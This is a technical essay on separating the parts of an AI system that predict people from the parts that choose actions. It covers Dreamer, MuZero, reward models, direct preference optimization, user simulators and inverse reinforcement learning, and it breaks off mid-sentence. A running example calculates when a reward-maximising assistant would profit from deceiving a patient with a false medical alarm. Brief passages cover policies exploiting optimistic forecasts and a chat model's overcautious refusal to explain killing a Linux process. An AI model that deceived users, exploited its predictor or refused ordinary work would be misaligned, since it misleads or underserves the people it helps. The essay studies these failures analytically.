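# Should the Model That Predicts Humans Be Separate from the Model That Serves Them?

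## The two jobs and the parts that do them

An AI system that helps people has two jobs. It predicts what people and the world will do, and it chooses how to help. A navigation app predicts how long each route will take, which depends partly on what other drivers do, and then recommends one. Some systems give the two jobs to different components, which engineers can train, test and replace separately. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude does both jobs with a single neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers (the weights) that training adjusts.

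Researchers lean different ways on whether one model should do both jobs. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, distinguished language models that predict text from those that act, and suggested that general systems might combine the two kinds instead of relying on the acting model for both jobs. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, also treats prediction and action as distinct capabilities, but holds that one network with one training objective can learn both.

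Three components recur in these designs: a predictor, a reward model and a policy. Developers train the *predictor* to forecast what will happen, including what people will do, and judge it on accuracy alone. The *human model* is the part of the predictor that covers people's beliefs, choices and reactions. A *world model* is a predictor that takes a situation and an action and returns the likely next situation. Zhu uses the term more broadly, for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics, and Li and colleagues apply it to plain text predictors. Developers train the *reward model* on human judgements to score outcomes or replies. The *policy* chooses the action or the reply. In Zhu's formal definition, it takes the task and everything the system has observed and done so far, and returns a probability for each available action.

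### Joining the forecast to the score

One formula connects the three parts:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, R(a, s')$$

Here $s$ is the present situation, $a$ is a candidate action and $s'$ is a situation that might follow. The predictor supplies $P$, the chance of each $s'$ if the system does $a$. The reward model supplies $R$, a score for how good it is to do $a$ and end up in $s'$. An action's expected reward is the sum of the scores of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's chance. The policy picks the action with the highest expected reward.

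Suppose an assistant looks after a person who forgets to take medicine. It can send no reminder, a gentle reminder, or a falsely alarming one (say, that one missed dose will mean a night in hospital). The predictor gives the chance that the person takes the pill in each case, and the reward model gives 1 point for a pill taken and 0 otherwise. The last column subtracts 0.3 if the assistant deceives the person.

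| Action | Predicted chance the pill is taken | Expected reward, pills only | Expected reward, deception costs 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Gentle reminder | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| False alarm | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

If the reward counts only pills taken, the false alarm scores highest. If the reward also subtracts 0.3 for deceiving the person, the gentle reminder scores highest and the false alarm scores the same as sending nothing. The forecast is the same in both cases. The assistant still sends the false alarm if the penalty is below 0.15, the difference between 0.85 and 0.70. A developer could not learn from a better forecast whether the right penalty is 0.1 or 0.3.

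One might hope that a more far-sighted predictor would take care of honesty by itself, since people stop believing an assistant that has lied to them. The formula extends to many steps, so it's possible to check. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gets the probability of a whole course of events by multiplying the chance of the starting situation by the chances of all the choices and of all the changes that follow them. For two days that begin in a known situation $s_1$, the product is

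$$\pi(a_1 \mid s_1)\, P(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1)\, \pi(a_2 \mid s_2)\, P(s_3 \mid s_2, a_2)$$

where $\pi$ gives the policy's chance of picking an action. The two jobs alternate inside the product. Each $\pi$ is a choice, and each $P$ is the world's response, which a learned predictor tries to match. Lambert's example is a thermostat, which controls the heater but has no say in how fast the room warms. In the medicine case the person stands where the room stands.

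Now suppose that the person sees through a false alarm by the next morning, and from then on takes the pill with a probability of only 0.45, whatever the message. Over two days, a false alarm today yields 0.85 + 0.45 = 1.30 expected pills, less than the 1.40 from two gentle reminders. But a gentle reminder today and a false alarm tomorrow yield 0.70 + 0.85 = 1.55, more than either. The longer forecast only moves the lie to the last day it covers. (If the person never notices, lying on both days yields 1.70.) With the 0.3 penalty, the plan that ends in a lie drops to 1.25, and two gentle reminders become the best choice.

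A *descriptive* claim is about what people do, and a *normative* claim is about what ought to be done. The 0.70 is descriptive and one could test it by sending many gentle reminders and counting pills, but no such count would confirm the 0.3, which is normative. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) apply this distinction to language models and point out that playing a game differs from predicting how people play it. They note that a model that played the equilibrium strategy of game theory would predict real players badly, because people systematically depart from that strategy.

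The reward model falls on both sides of this distinction. It learns from descriptive data, a record of which answers particular raters preferred, but its scores are used normatively, as the standard the policy is trained to meet. If the raters happened to like alarming messages, a reward model could match their judgements perfectly and still lead the assistant to give bad answers.

### How a chat assistant comes to do both jobs

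A chat assistant starts out as a predictor. A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, over a very large collection of documents, so it continues whatever text it is given. In Lambert's example, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because a list of questions is a plausible document. Most of an assistant's ability comes from this stage, according to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many other methods in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

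*Post-training* is the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers first show the network examples of questions with good answers, then apply reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Post-training used to take a small share of the computing. Lambert reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek spent 147,000 processor-hours on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, against 2.8 million on training the base model, and adds that the scale of post-training has grown dramatically since the autumn of 2024.

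*Reinforcement learning* improves a policy by trial and error. The system acts and receives a reward, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. Lambert's thermostat earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, and over many rounds it settles on heating when the room is cold. Some versions of reinforcement learning learn an explicit predictor and plan with it (model-based reinforcement learning), while others learn a policy directly from experience.

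The usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback for chat assistants leaves out half of the formula. As Lambert describes it, training draws a prompt from a dataset, the network writes one reply, a reward model scores the reply, and the episode ends. A developer can set up longer conversations, but in the standard version the reply has no effect on the next prompt, so there is no $s'$ and no forecast of how the person reacts. An assistant trained this way to write medicine reminders would get a score for the wording of the message, and nobody would check whether the person took the pill. Any forecast of the reminder's effect would have come from the raters, who may not have considered it.

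Post-training also gives the network little practice at predicting people, because developers normally exclude the user's messages from the training loss. Whatever model of people the assistant has must therefore come largely from the base model, and post-training may damage it. Shapira and colleagues found that base models beat the assistants made from them by nearly ten to one at predicting human choices in multi-round games, though the assistants did better in one-shot games.

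### Three degrees of separation

"Separate" can mean at least three things, and later evidence bears on them differently.

The strictest form of separation is *different weights*. One network forecasts, another chooses, and they share no parameters. Zhu cites several web-browsing agents of this type, in which a separate simulator predicts what a click or a form entry will do and the agent plans with those predictions. A developer of the medicine assistant could replace the policy without changing any forecast. The two networks are still not fully independent, because they may have learned from the same data and the policy acts on the predictor's output.

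A looser arrangement is *different training signals on shared weights*. A shared network body processes the input and feeds two small output sections (heads). Developers train one head to match what happened next and the other, the policy head, to match good actions. Robotics offers a practical reason to share. Zhu notes that a robot arm's action may consist of seven numbers, while a camera image can contain millions of pixel values, so predicting the next image provides far more to learn from in each example. But training the policy head also changes the shared body, which changes the forecasts.

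Some designs fall between these two. They keep separate modules for video and action but let information pass between them while the system runs, and neither module works alone. A video module that receives the planned action forecasts its consequences, and an action module that receives the forecast can use it to choose what to do.

The weakest degree is *one network whose predictions can be read out apart from its choices*. Zhu shows how this is possible with a language model. Write an interaction as one long sequence: the task, an observation, an action, the next observation, and so on. By the chain rule of probability,

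$$p(o_{t+1}, a_t \mid h_t, g) = \pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)\; p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, g)$$

where $h_t$ is the history so far, $g$ is the task, $a_t$ is the action and $o_{t+1}$ is what the system observes next. The first factor on the right is a policy and the second is a world model. A network that learns to continue such sequences learns both, and which one a reader gets depends on where in the sequence they stop and look. With the medicine assistant, one could stop before the message to see what the network would send, or supply the message and see what chance it gives to the pill.

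Shapira and colleagues gave a model the rules and the record of a bargaining game and, without letting it write anything, used its probabilities for "accept" and "reject" as the next word as their forecast. These figures become unreliable when a model puts most of its probability on other words, so they discarded any pair of base model and assistant in which either one gave the decision words less than 80% of its probability on average. Zhu cautions, more fundamentally, that a model can produce plausible sequences without being accurate about the effects of unfamiliar actions or about the distant future.

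Another difficulty with reading a forecast out of a shared network is that the network's choice may not depend on it. Zhu describes Fast-WAM, a robot model trained jointly to predict video and to act, which performs competitively when it produces actions without generating predicted frames. The prediction training may still have shaped what the network represents, but an overseer who asked such a system for a forecast would get an extra output that might not explain the action. In a system that explicitly computes the expected-reward formula, the forecast is always an input to the choice.

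Whether to separate the jobs, and to what degree, depends on three questions. The first is whether separation helps oversight. A person who can inspect the 0.85 and the 0.3 separately might be able to tell a bad forecast from a bad value, if the policy actually uses both. The second is what leaks between the parts through shared weights, shared data, and the reactions of the people whom the system predicts. The third is what risks a predictor without values creates. The component that gives the false alarm a 0.85 chance of working does not consider whether the person should take the pill, and it would give an equally good estimate to someone who wanted to frighten the same person into making a bank transfer.

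## Where existing designs draw the line between prediction and choice

Engineers already separate prediction from choice in several ways, usually to reduce real-world trials or improve performance, and seldom for oversight. Four designs illustrate this range, two from games and robotics, where the world responds to every action, and two from the training of chat assistants. How separate a predictor and a policy are depends partly on whether they share weights, and at least as much on which errors training corrects in each.

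### Dreamer: a policy that practises inside a predictor

Dreamer is a series of reinforcement-learning systems that learn a world model from recorded experience and then train a policy on situations that the world model generates. The idea goes back to a 2018 system by Ha and Schmidhuber. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes that system as having three parts, each with a different objective. An encoder learned to compress and reconstruct images, a memory model learned to forecast the encoder's next output, and a controller learned to score well inside those forecasts. On a task in the shooting game VizDoom, a controller trained only in the forecasts also worked in the real game.

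*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version of Dreamer, which has three networks: a world model, a critic and an actor. The world model compresses each image or sensor reading into a code, predicts the next code from the current one and the action, and predicts the reward. A decoder turns the code back into an image. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. The actor is the policy, which chooses the actions. The world model learns from recordings of real play, while the actor learns only from 16-step simulated sequences, which the Dreamer papers call imagined.

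The policy never uses the decoder's images, but having to rebuild the image stops the encoder from giving every input the same code. Zhu points out that identical codes would make the next code perfectly predictable and give a planner no information. In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) used Dreamer to train four physical robots, one of which learned to roll over, stand up and walk in an hour. They note that the decoder also lets people look at the forecasts. A world model of this kind is descriptive, because training corrects it whenever it gets the observed world wrong, even in details that have no bearing on the task.

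Sixteen steps is a short horizon, and in the medicine example a short horizon moved the lie to the last day of the forecast. The critic is Dreamer's answer to this. In the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, the target for a simulated situation is

$$V_t = \hat r_t + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,v(s_{t+1}) + \lambda V_{t+1}\big]$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward, $v$ is the critic's estimate and $\gamma$, a number just below 1, discounts later rewards. The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight goes to the simulated rewards further on, as opposed to the critic's estimate for the next step. At the end of the sequence, the critic's estimate stands in for everything that would have followed.

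With $\gamma = 0.9$ and an accurate critic, a person who takes the pill with probability 0.70 every day yields 0.70/(1 − 0.9) = 7.0 discounted pills. A person who has caught the assistant lying, and takes it with probability 0.45 from then on, yields 4.5. On the last simulated day, a false alarm now scores 0.85 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.90, and a gentle reminder scores 0.70 + 0.9 × 7.0 = 7.00. Lying no longer scores higher on any day. If the person never notices, though, daily false alarms score 8.5, more than the 7.0 for daily gentle reminders, so the 0.3 penalty is still needed.

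The world model's forecasts shape the policy, but the policy's score never changes the forecasts. Wu and colleagues explain that letting it do so would produce "incorrect and overly optimistic model predictions". If training for reward could alter the predictor, one easy way to improve the false alarm's score would be to raise its forecast from 0.85 to 1. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) reports that the second version of Dreamer also keeps the world model fixed while the actor and critic learn. Even with this separation, a policy can find actions for which the forecasts are too optimistic, a problem that *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls model exploitation.

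The boundary also leaves the reward on the predictor's side. Dreamer's reward predictor is trained together with the rest of the world model, so the task partly influences what the codes represent. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) defines a world model as comprising the dynamics, the reward and the range of tasks. An overseer can still read the predicted reward separately from the predicted states. Wu and colleagues mention that a developer could also write the reward by hand, as a function of the decoded sensor readings, which would remove it from the learned predictor altogether.

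### One transformer with a one-way mask

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes the latest version, Dreamer 4, which replaces the separate networks with a single transformer (the type of network behind most language models). The transformer handles the forecasts, the policy and the reward, but still separates prediction from choice internally. The researchers trained it in three phases on 2,541 hours of recorded play in the video game Minecraft.

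First, the network learned to predict the video. It needed few records of which keys the players had pressed. With records for only 100 hours of video, its predictions of what an action would do scored 85% as high on one measure of image quality as those of a model trained with records for all the hours, and they matched that model's score on another measure.

In the second phase the team added extra inputs, called agent tokens, that carry the current task and feed a policy head and a reward head. A mask lets the agent tokens receive information from the rest of the network but stops them from passing any back, so the task can affect the forecast only through the actions. Players who set out to find diamonds find more of them, so without the mask the network might learn to forecast diamonds whenever that was the task, whatever the player did.

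In the third phase, the team froze the transformer and trained only the policy head and a value head, which serves as the critic, on simulated play. They report that training the whole network brings small additional benefits, so the strict boundary gave up little, at least in this case. Training the whole network also takes more computing, and the prediction losses must stay on so that the network does not lose its ability to forecast.

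Hafner and colleagues also divided the training data. In the later phases, half of the sequences showed a player succeeding at one of the tasks, and the other half were drawn without regard to success. They trained the policy to imitate the successful half, but trained the forecasts only on the other half so that the forecasts would not be optimistic. A medicine predictor trained mostly on days when the person took the pill would likewise predict success for almost any message.

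Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 test games without having practised in the real game. The rate is low, but the task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and no earlier agent had learned to do it from recordings alone.

By the earlier classification, this design applies different training signals to shared weights, since the second phase adjusts the shared body for all three purposes at once. The forecast is also used early, during training. In the third version of Dreamer, the actor picks actions without looking ahead. It reads the world model's encoding of the present situation, but nothing computes the expected-reward formula when it acts. As with Fast-WAM, an overseer who asked for a forecast might not learn the reason for the choice.

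### MuZero: a predictor of its own score

MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, looks ahead before it acts. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, which AlphaZero had. The first of its three functions turns the board or screen into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns the next hidden state and a reward. The third returns a suggested policy and a value, an estimate of the rewards to come. Before each move, MuZero explores 800 simulated continuations in a board game, or 50 in an Atari video game, and favours the moves that the search visited most.

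On a diagram, this is a cleaner separation than Dreamer's. The training objective shows how little of it is prediction of the world:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\big(\ell^{\,r}_k + \ell^{\,v}_k + \ell^{\,p}_k\big)$$

For each of $K = 5$ steps ahead, the three terms measure the error in the reward, value and policy. A small further term keeps the weights from growing. The policy is trained to match how often the system's own search visited each move. No term compares the hidden state with the next board, and Schrittwieser and colleagues say that the hidden state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". One training process adjusts all three functions together.

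They chose this deliberately. If engineers train the model first and plan with it afterwards, they argue, nothing fits the model to the needs of planning, and most of its capacity may go into detail that no decision depends on. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this argument into a theory. Its basic operation is the Bellman update, which re-estimates a situation's value from one step of looking ahead:

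$$(T_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\,\big]$$

Here the policy $\pi$ picks the action $a$, the model supplies the reward $r$ and the next situation $s'$, and $v$ is any function that assigns values to situations. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same update for every combination of a policy and a value function from those sets.

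A gentle reminder could work equally well in two worlds where people miss their pills for different reasons. In world A the person takes the pill with probability 0.70, forgets it with probability 0.25, and refuses it because of nausea with probability 0.05. In world B the last two probabilities are swapped. The reward is 1 for a pill taken, and the following days are worth 7.0 whatever happened today. With a discount factor of 0.9, the update is 0.70 + 0.9 × 7.0 = 7.00 in both worlds. Training on values alone therefore cannot distinguish a model of A from a model of B, though a doctor would want to know which world this is. If a second value function subtracts a point for nausea, the updates differ. Grimm and colleagues prove the general result that as the sets of policies and value functions grow, fewer models remain equivalent, until only the true one is left. In a world with finitely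 many situations, a model must be the true one if it gives the right updates for as many independent value functions as there are situations, under policies that between them try every action.

They also give an example with three situations, in which the less accurate model leads to the better choice. The agent earns a point each time it arrives in the first situation, and the other two always lead back there, so the best action in the first is the one most likely to keep it there. The model is too simple to be right because it has to assign the same probability to staying in the first situation as to moving to the third.

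| Chances when acting in situation 1 | Stay in 1 | Move to 2 | Move to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action *a*, true | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Action *a*, model fitted for accuracy | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Action *a*, model fitted for value | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Action *b*, true and in both models | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The model fitted for accuracy wrongly picks *b*, since 0.4 is more than 0.3. The model fitted for value correctly picks *a*, but it assigns zero probability to an outcome that happens 40% of the time and 50% to one that never happens. How much the wrong choice counts against descriptive models depends on how restricted they are. With enough data, a descriptive model able to represent the true probabilities would have learned them and picked *a* too. In the experiments by Grimm and colleagues, fitting for value helped most where the models were most restricted, so the case for it probably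 weakens as networks get larger.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, under a smoothness assumption, minimising a variant of MuZero's loss also minimises a value-equivalence loss for the policy that gathered the data. The model should therefore be less accurate for other policies. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested this on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. The model was generally not accurate enough to evaluate policies, and its accuracy fell the further a policy departed from the one that had collected the data. MuZero can still plan with this model because its search is biased towards moves that its own policy makes likely, and the model is more reliable for those moves.

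This removes much of the benefit a developer might want from separate parts. A developer who switched to a more cautious policy could not trust the old model's forecasts for it. A MuZero-style medicine assistant would have a separate predictor but no readable model of the human, because the hidden state after a false alarm would only have to support forecasts of the assistant's own rewards and moves.

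### Reward models, and how to fold them into the policy

The usual training of chat assistants predicts something else again, namely people's verdicts. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, describe the pipeline. Raters compare replies to the same prompt, most simply by picking the better of two. A reward model, typically a language model with a new output section that returns a single number, then learns scores that fit those choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

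$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

If the gentle reminder scores 1.2 and the false alarm 0.4, the formula gives a 69% probability that a rater prefers the gentle one. This probability depends only on the gap of 0.8, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change it. Training maximises the probability of the raters' actual choices by minimising $\log(1+e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}}-r_{\text{chosen}}})$ over all the comparisons. According to Lambert and Calandra, reward models in practice agree with at most 60–75% of comparisons that they did not train on.

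So far the reward model is a small human model, and in the next stage its scores become the policy's target. The policy starts as a copy of an existing model $\pi_0$, and training maximises the average, over the policy's own replies $y$ to a prompt $x$, of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

The second term, whose average is known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Developers include it because the reward model's scores are least reliable for replies unlike those the raters compared. If the policy could take any form, the best one would be

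$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Say the starting model sends the false alarm 80% of the time and the gentle reminder 20%. With the score gap of 0.8 and a stiff penalty of $\beta = 1$, the gentle reminder rises only to 36%. With $\beta = 0.2$ it rises to 93%.

This design strictly separates the reward model from the policy. They have different weights and training signals, and training the policy does not change the reward model. Lambert and Calandra argue that each part can do well by its own measure while the whole system does badly, as when a Llama 2 chat model refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. They call this problem *objective mismatch*, a term from model-based reinforcement learning, where an accurate world model may not be the one that leads to the most reward. A similar concern motivated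 MuZero's joint training.

*Direct preference optimization*, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the boundary. The derivation takes the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it drops out of the difference that the Bradley-Terry formula needs:

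$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

with $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. Every quantity on the right is a probability that one of the two language models gives to a reply. Developers can therefore fit the policy straight to the comparisons, with no reward model and no trial and error. In the example, the gentle reminder went from 20% to 93% and the false alarm from 80% to 7%. Putting those changes into the formula with $\beta = 0.2$ gives back the gap of 0.8, apart from rounding.

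So anyone who has both the starting model and the trained one can still compute the reward, but they cannot edit it separately from the trained model. With an explicit reward model, a developer worried about deception could subtract 0.3 from the score of every deceptive message and retrain the policy. The basic form of direct preference optimization has no separate score to change, so the developer would have to collect or relabel comparisons.

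### A simulated person as the environment

Neither version of the preference pipeline forecasts what the person does after reading the reply. Putting a simulated person on the other side of the conversation restores the missing $P$. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, describe the user as "the environment's transition function", another name for $P$. In symbols,

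$$u_{t+1} \sim P_{\text{user}}(\,\cdot \mid o_t, a_t, z), \qquad o_{t+1} = (o_t, a_t, u_{t+1})$$

where $o_t$ is the conversation so far, $a_t$ is the assistant's reply, $u_{t+1}$ is the user's next message and $z$ is what the user wants out of the conversation. In Dreamer's world model, a person would be one more thing in the scene. Here the predictor is all human model.

The simulator receives the user's goal $z$, which Suh and colleagues had a language model extract from real conversations. The assistant receives only the conversation, as it would with a real user, who seldom explains everything. After at most five user messages, two other language models read the whole conversation and the goal, and each scores the conversation from 0 to 10. The assistant's reward is the average of the two scores. These two judges supply $R$, the simulator supplies $P$, and reinforcement learning adjusts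 only the assistant.

Whether a user simulator is a predictor depends on its training signal. The most common kind is an ordinary chat assistant instructed to play a user. Its post-training taught it to answer users, not to predict them, so it is a policy being used as a predictor. Suh and colleagues note that such simulators write predictable messages, which makes the simulated world almost deterministic, whereas real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and lose patience. They instead further trained a model on the users' side of WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. This simulator is fully descriptive, and people also preferred the assistant trained with it.

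The simulators and assistants have separate weights, but all started from models in the Qwen2.5 family. Both kinds of simulator started from a post-trained 14-billion-parameter model, and the assistants started from smaller models.

After training, the developer deploys the assistant to real people without the simulator. Developers normally stop using reward models at that point too. Of the four designs, only MuZero computes forecasts when choosing an action, and its forecasts are the least informative about the world.

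| Design | What the predictor learns to match | What trains the policy | Where the boundary runs | Forecast computed when acting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | Recorded observations and rewards | Predicted reward in simulated sequences | Policy training does not alter the forecasts; separate networks up to version 3, a mask and frozen weights in version 4 | No, though the policy reads the world model's code |
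| MuZero | Rewards, values and the search's own moves | The results of its own search | Between functions that train jointly | Yes |
| Reward modelling | Raters' choices between replies | The reward model's score, minus a penalty for drift | Between two networks; direct preference optimization removes it | No |
| User simulator and assistant | Real users' messages, or nothing if an assistant plays the user | Judges' scores for whole conversations | Between networks, often with common ancestry | No |

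## Why predicting people does not reveal what they want

A good user simulator can predict how a person will respond to an assistant, but developers can't learn from it which responses the assistant should try to bring about. They might try to infer what people want from what they do. Researchers call this *inverse reinforcement learning*, because ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward to behaviour. *Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a naive plan of this kind from the late 2010s, which was to infer a reward function representing human values from a large database of human behaviour, such as the internet, and train an AI to maximise it. If that worked, developers could derive the reward model from the predictor and would have little reason to treat values as a separate problem.

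### Many sets of values fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed why the plan fails without further assumptions. They describe a person with two components. A reward function $R$ represents what the person wants, and a *planner* $p$ turns those wants into behaviour. The planner covers all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. An observer sees only what the two produce together:

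$$p(R) = \text{behaviour}$$

Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is. The theorem assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so a better predictor would not help reveal what the person wants.

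Suppose a person keeps skipping their medicine, and a predictor correctly gives a 20% chance that they take the pill on any given day. At least four explanations fit. The scores below measure how much the person values taking the pill compared with skipping it.

| Explanation | Score for taking the pill | How the person chooses | Chance of taking it | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetful, wants health | +1 | Remembers one day in five, and then takes it | 20% | A reminder |
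| Competent, does not want the drug | −1.39 | Usually picks the better option | 20% | No reminder, perhaps a talk with a doctor |
| Runs on habit | 0 | Does the same whatever they want | 20% | Nothing matters to them |
| Perverse, wants health | +1.39 | Usually picks the worse option | 20% | Taking the choice away |

(The ±1.39 comes from the logistic formula that reward models use, since $1/(1+e^{1.39})$ is about 0.20.)

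More evidence may not show which of the first two rows is correct. Suppose a loud alarm raises the chance that the person takes the drug to 70%. That suggests forgetfulness, but a competent person who dislikes the drug might also take it to stop the alarm. If the person says they want to be healthy, that statement is also behaviour, and someone who is tired of the subject might say the same. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this ambiguity can remain even after an observer has watched the person in enough different environments to resolve the ordinary ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning.

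They also use an earlier result to show how large the loss could be. If an assistant knows nothing about the planner, then for anything it does, some reward function exists under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible assistant could.

### Why preferring the simpler explanation does not help

Scientists often face more than one explanation for the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this preference would rule out at least the last two rows. They used a standard measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the explanation.

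A program for a planner and a reward function can produce the behaviour with one added instruction, to run the planner on the reward function. So no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The habit explanation comes very close to this minimum, because it consists of the behaviour plus a reward function that is zero everywhere. If the person's whole behaviour takes a million bits to describe, the habit explanation might take a million and a hundred. The forgetful explanation has to reproduce the same behaviour and also specify which of the skipped pills were lapses and how bad each lapse was. A learner that prefers short programs would therefore choose the habit explanation and conclude that the person wants nothing.

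The perverse explanation is just as hard to rule out. Reversing both the planner and every score in the second row leaves the behaviour unchanged. The two reversals add a few bits at most, so whichever explanation is true, one with exactly the opposite values is about equally simple. In a 2020 interview on the podcast AXRP, the AI researcher Rohin Shah agreed that nobody can tell the two explanations apart without additional assumptions.

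These results hold for programming languages in which operations such as reversing a score are short, which seems a mild condition. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the habit one. They point out that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and that a full account of someone's irrationality would have to include the size of every such effect. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, sometimes with their own earlier judgements. I would not rely much on the exact lengths, but even if the sensible explanation were the shortest, its exact opposite would be about as short.

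Choosing between the explanations requires an assumption about people that no record of behaviour could confirm. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and connect the problem to David Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. The most common is *noisy rationality*, which holds that people make mistakes at random but choose better options more often than worse ones. This rules out the habit and perverse explanations, but also the forgetful one, so an assistant that relied on it would conclude that the person does not want the drug. To reach the forgetful explanation, a developer could assume that choices made just after a reminder are better evidence of what people want than choices made without one. That is probably right for most patients, although it would mislead the assistant about a patient who only wants the alarm to stop.

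Another option is to look at how a person reaches a choice. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a very strong hand, and calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confident play that he has the better hand. She calls either way, but her reasoning uses the cards in the first case and Bob's manner in the second. This difference helps an observer only if they know what the steps in her reasoning stand for. A human model would also have to reason as Alice does, which training it to predict her choices accurately does not require.

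### What happens when the assumed human model is wrong

Any working method must assume something about how values lead to choices, and real people will depart from that assumption. Suppose taking the pill is worth 2 points to someone who is noisily rational, so they take it on 88% of the days when they remember. An assistant that assumes they never forget will infer the following values.

| Share of days they remember | Share of days they take the pill | Inferred value of the pill (true value 2) |
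|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88% | 2.00 |
| 90% | 79% | 1.34 |
| 60% | 53% | 0.11 |
| 20% | 18% | −1.54 |

A little forgetting shrinks the estimate, and a lot of it reverses the sign. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies exactly which errors are harmless, meaning that with unlimited data the inferred values still recommend the same best behaviour as the true ones. If the observer assumes that people always act optimally, no error is harmless. If the observer assumes that people are noisily rational, the recommendation stays right as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often. That is why the sign in the table is still right at 53% and wrong at 18%. But if the inferred values must also correctly rank all the inferior ways of behaving, the only harmless error is about how noisy the person is.

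Skalse and Abate found less tolerance for errors about time. Suppose a pill causes one point of nausea today and brings a health benefit in ten days. A person who discounts the future by 20% a day will refuse it unless the benefit is worth more than 9.3 points. An assistant that assumes a discount of 1% a day would infer from the refusal that the benefit is worth less than 1.1 points. Skalse and Abate prove that, with nearly any natural human model, a wrong assumption about the discount rate or the results of actions removes the guarantee. They add that a nearly correct rate will presumably give nearly correct results, but they did not analyse that case.

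In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied human models that are only slightly wrong, and proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result is that in tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, for any assumed human model and any set of observations, there is a possible person who differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose inferred values are badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. They constructed this person by changing the probabilities only at the exact actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

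The encouraging result is a bound on the average error:

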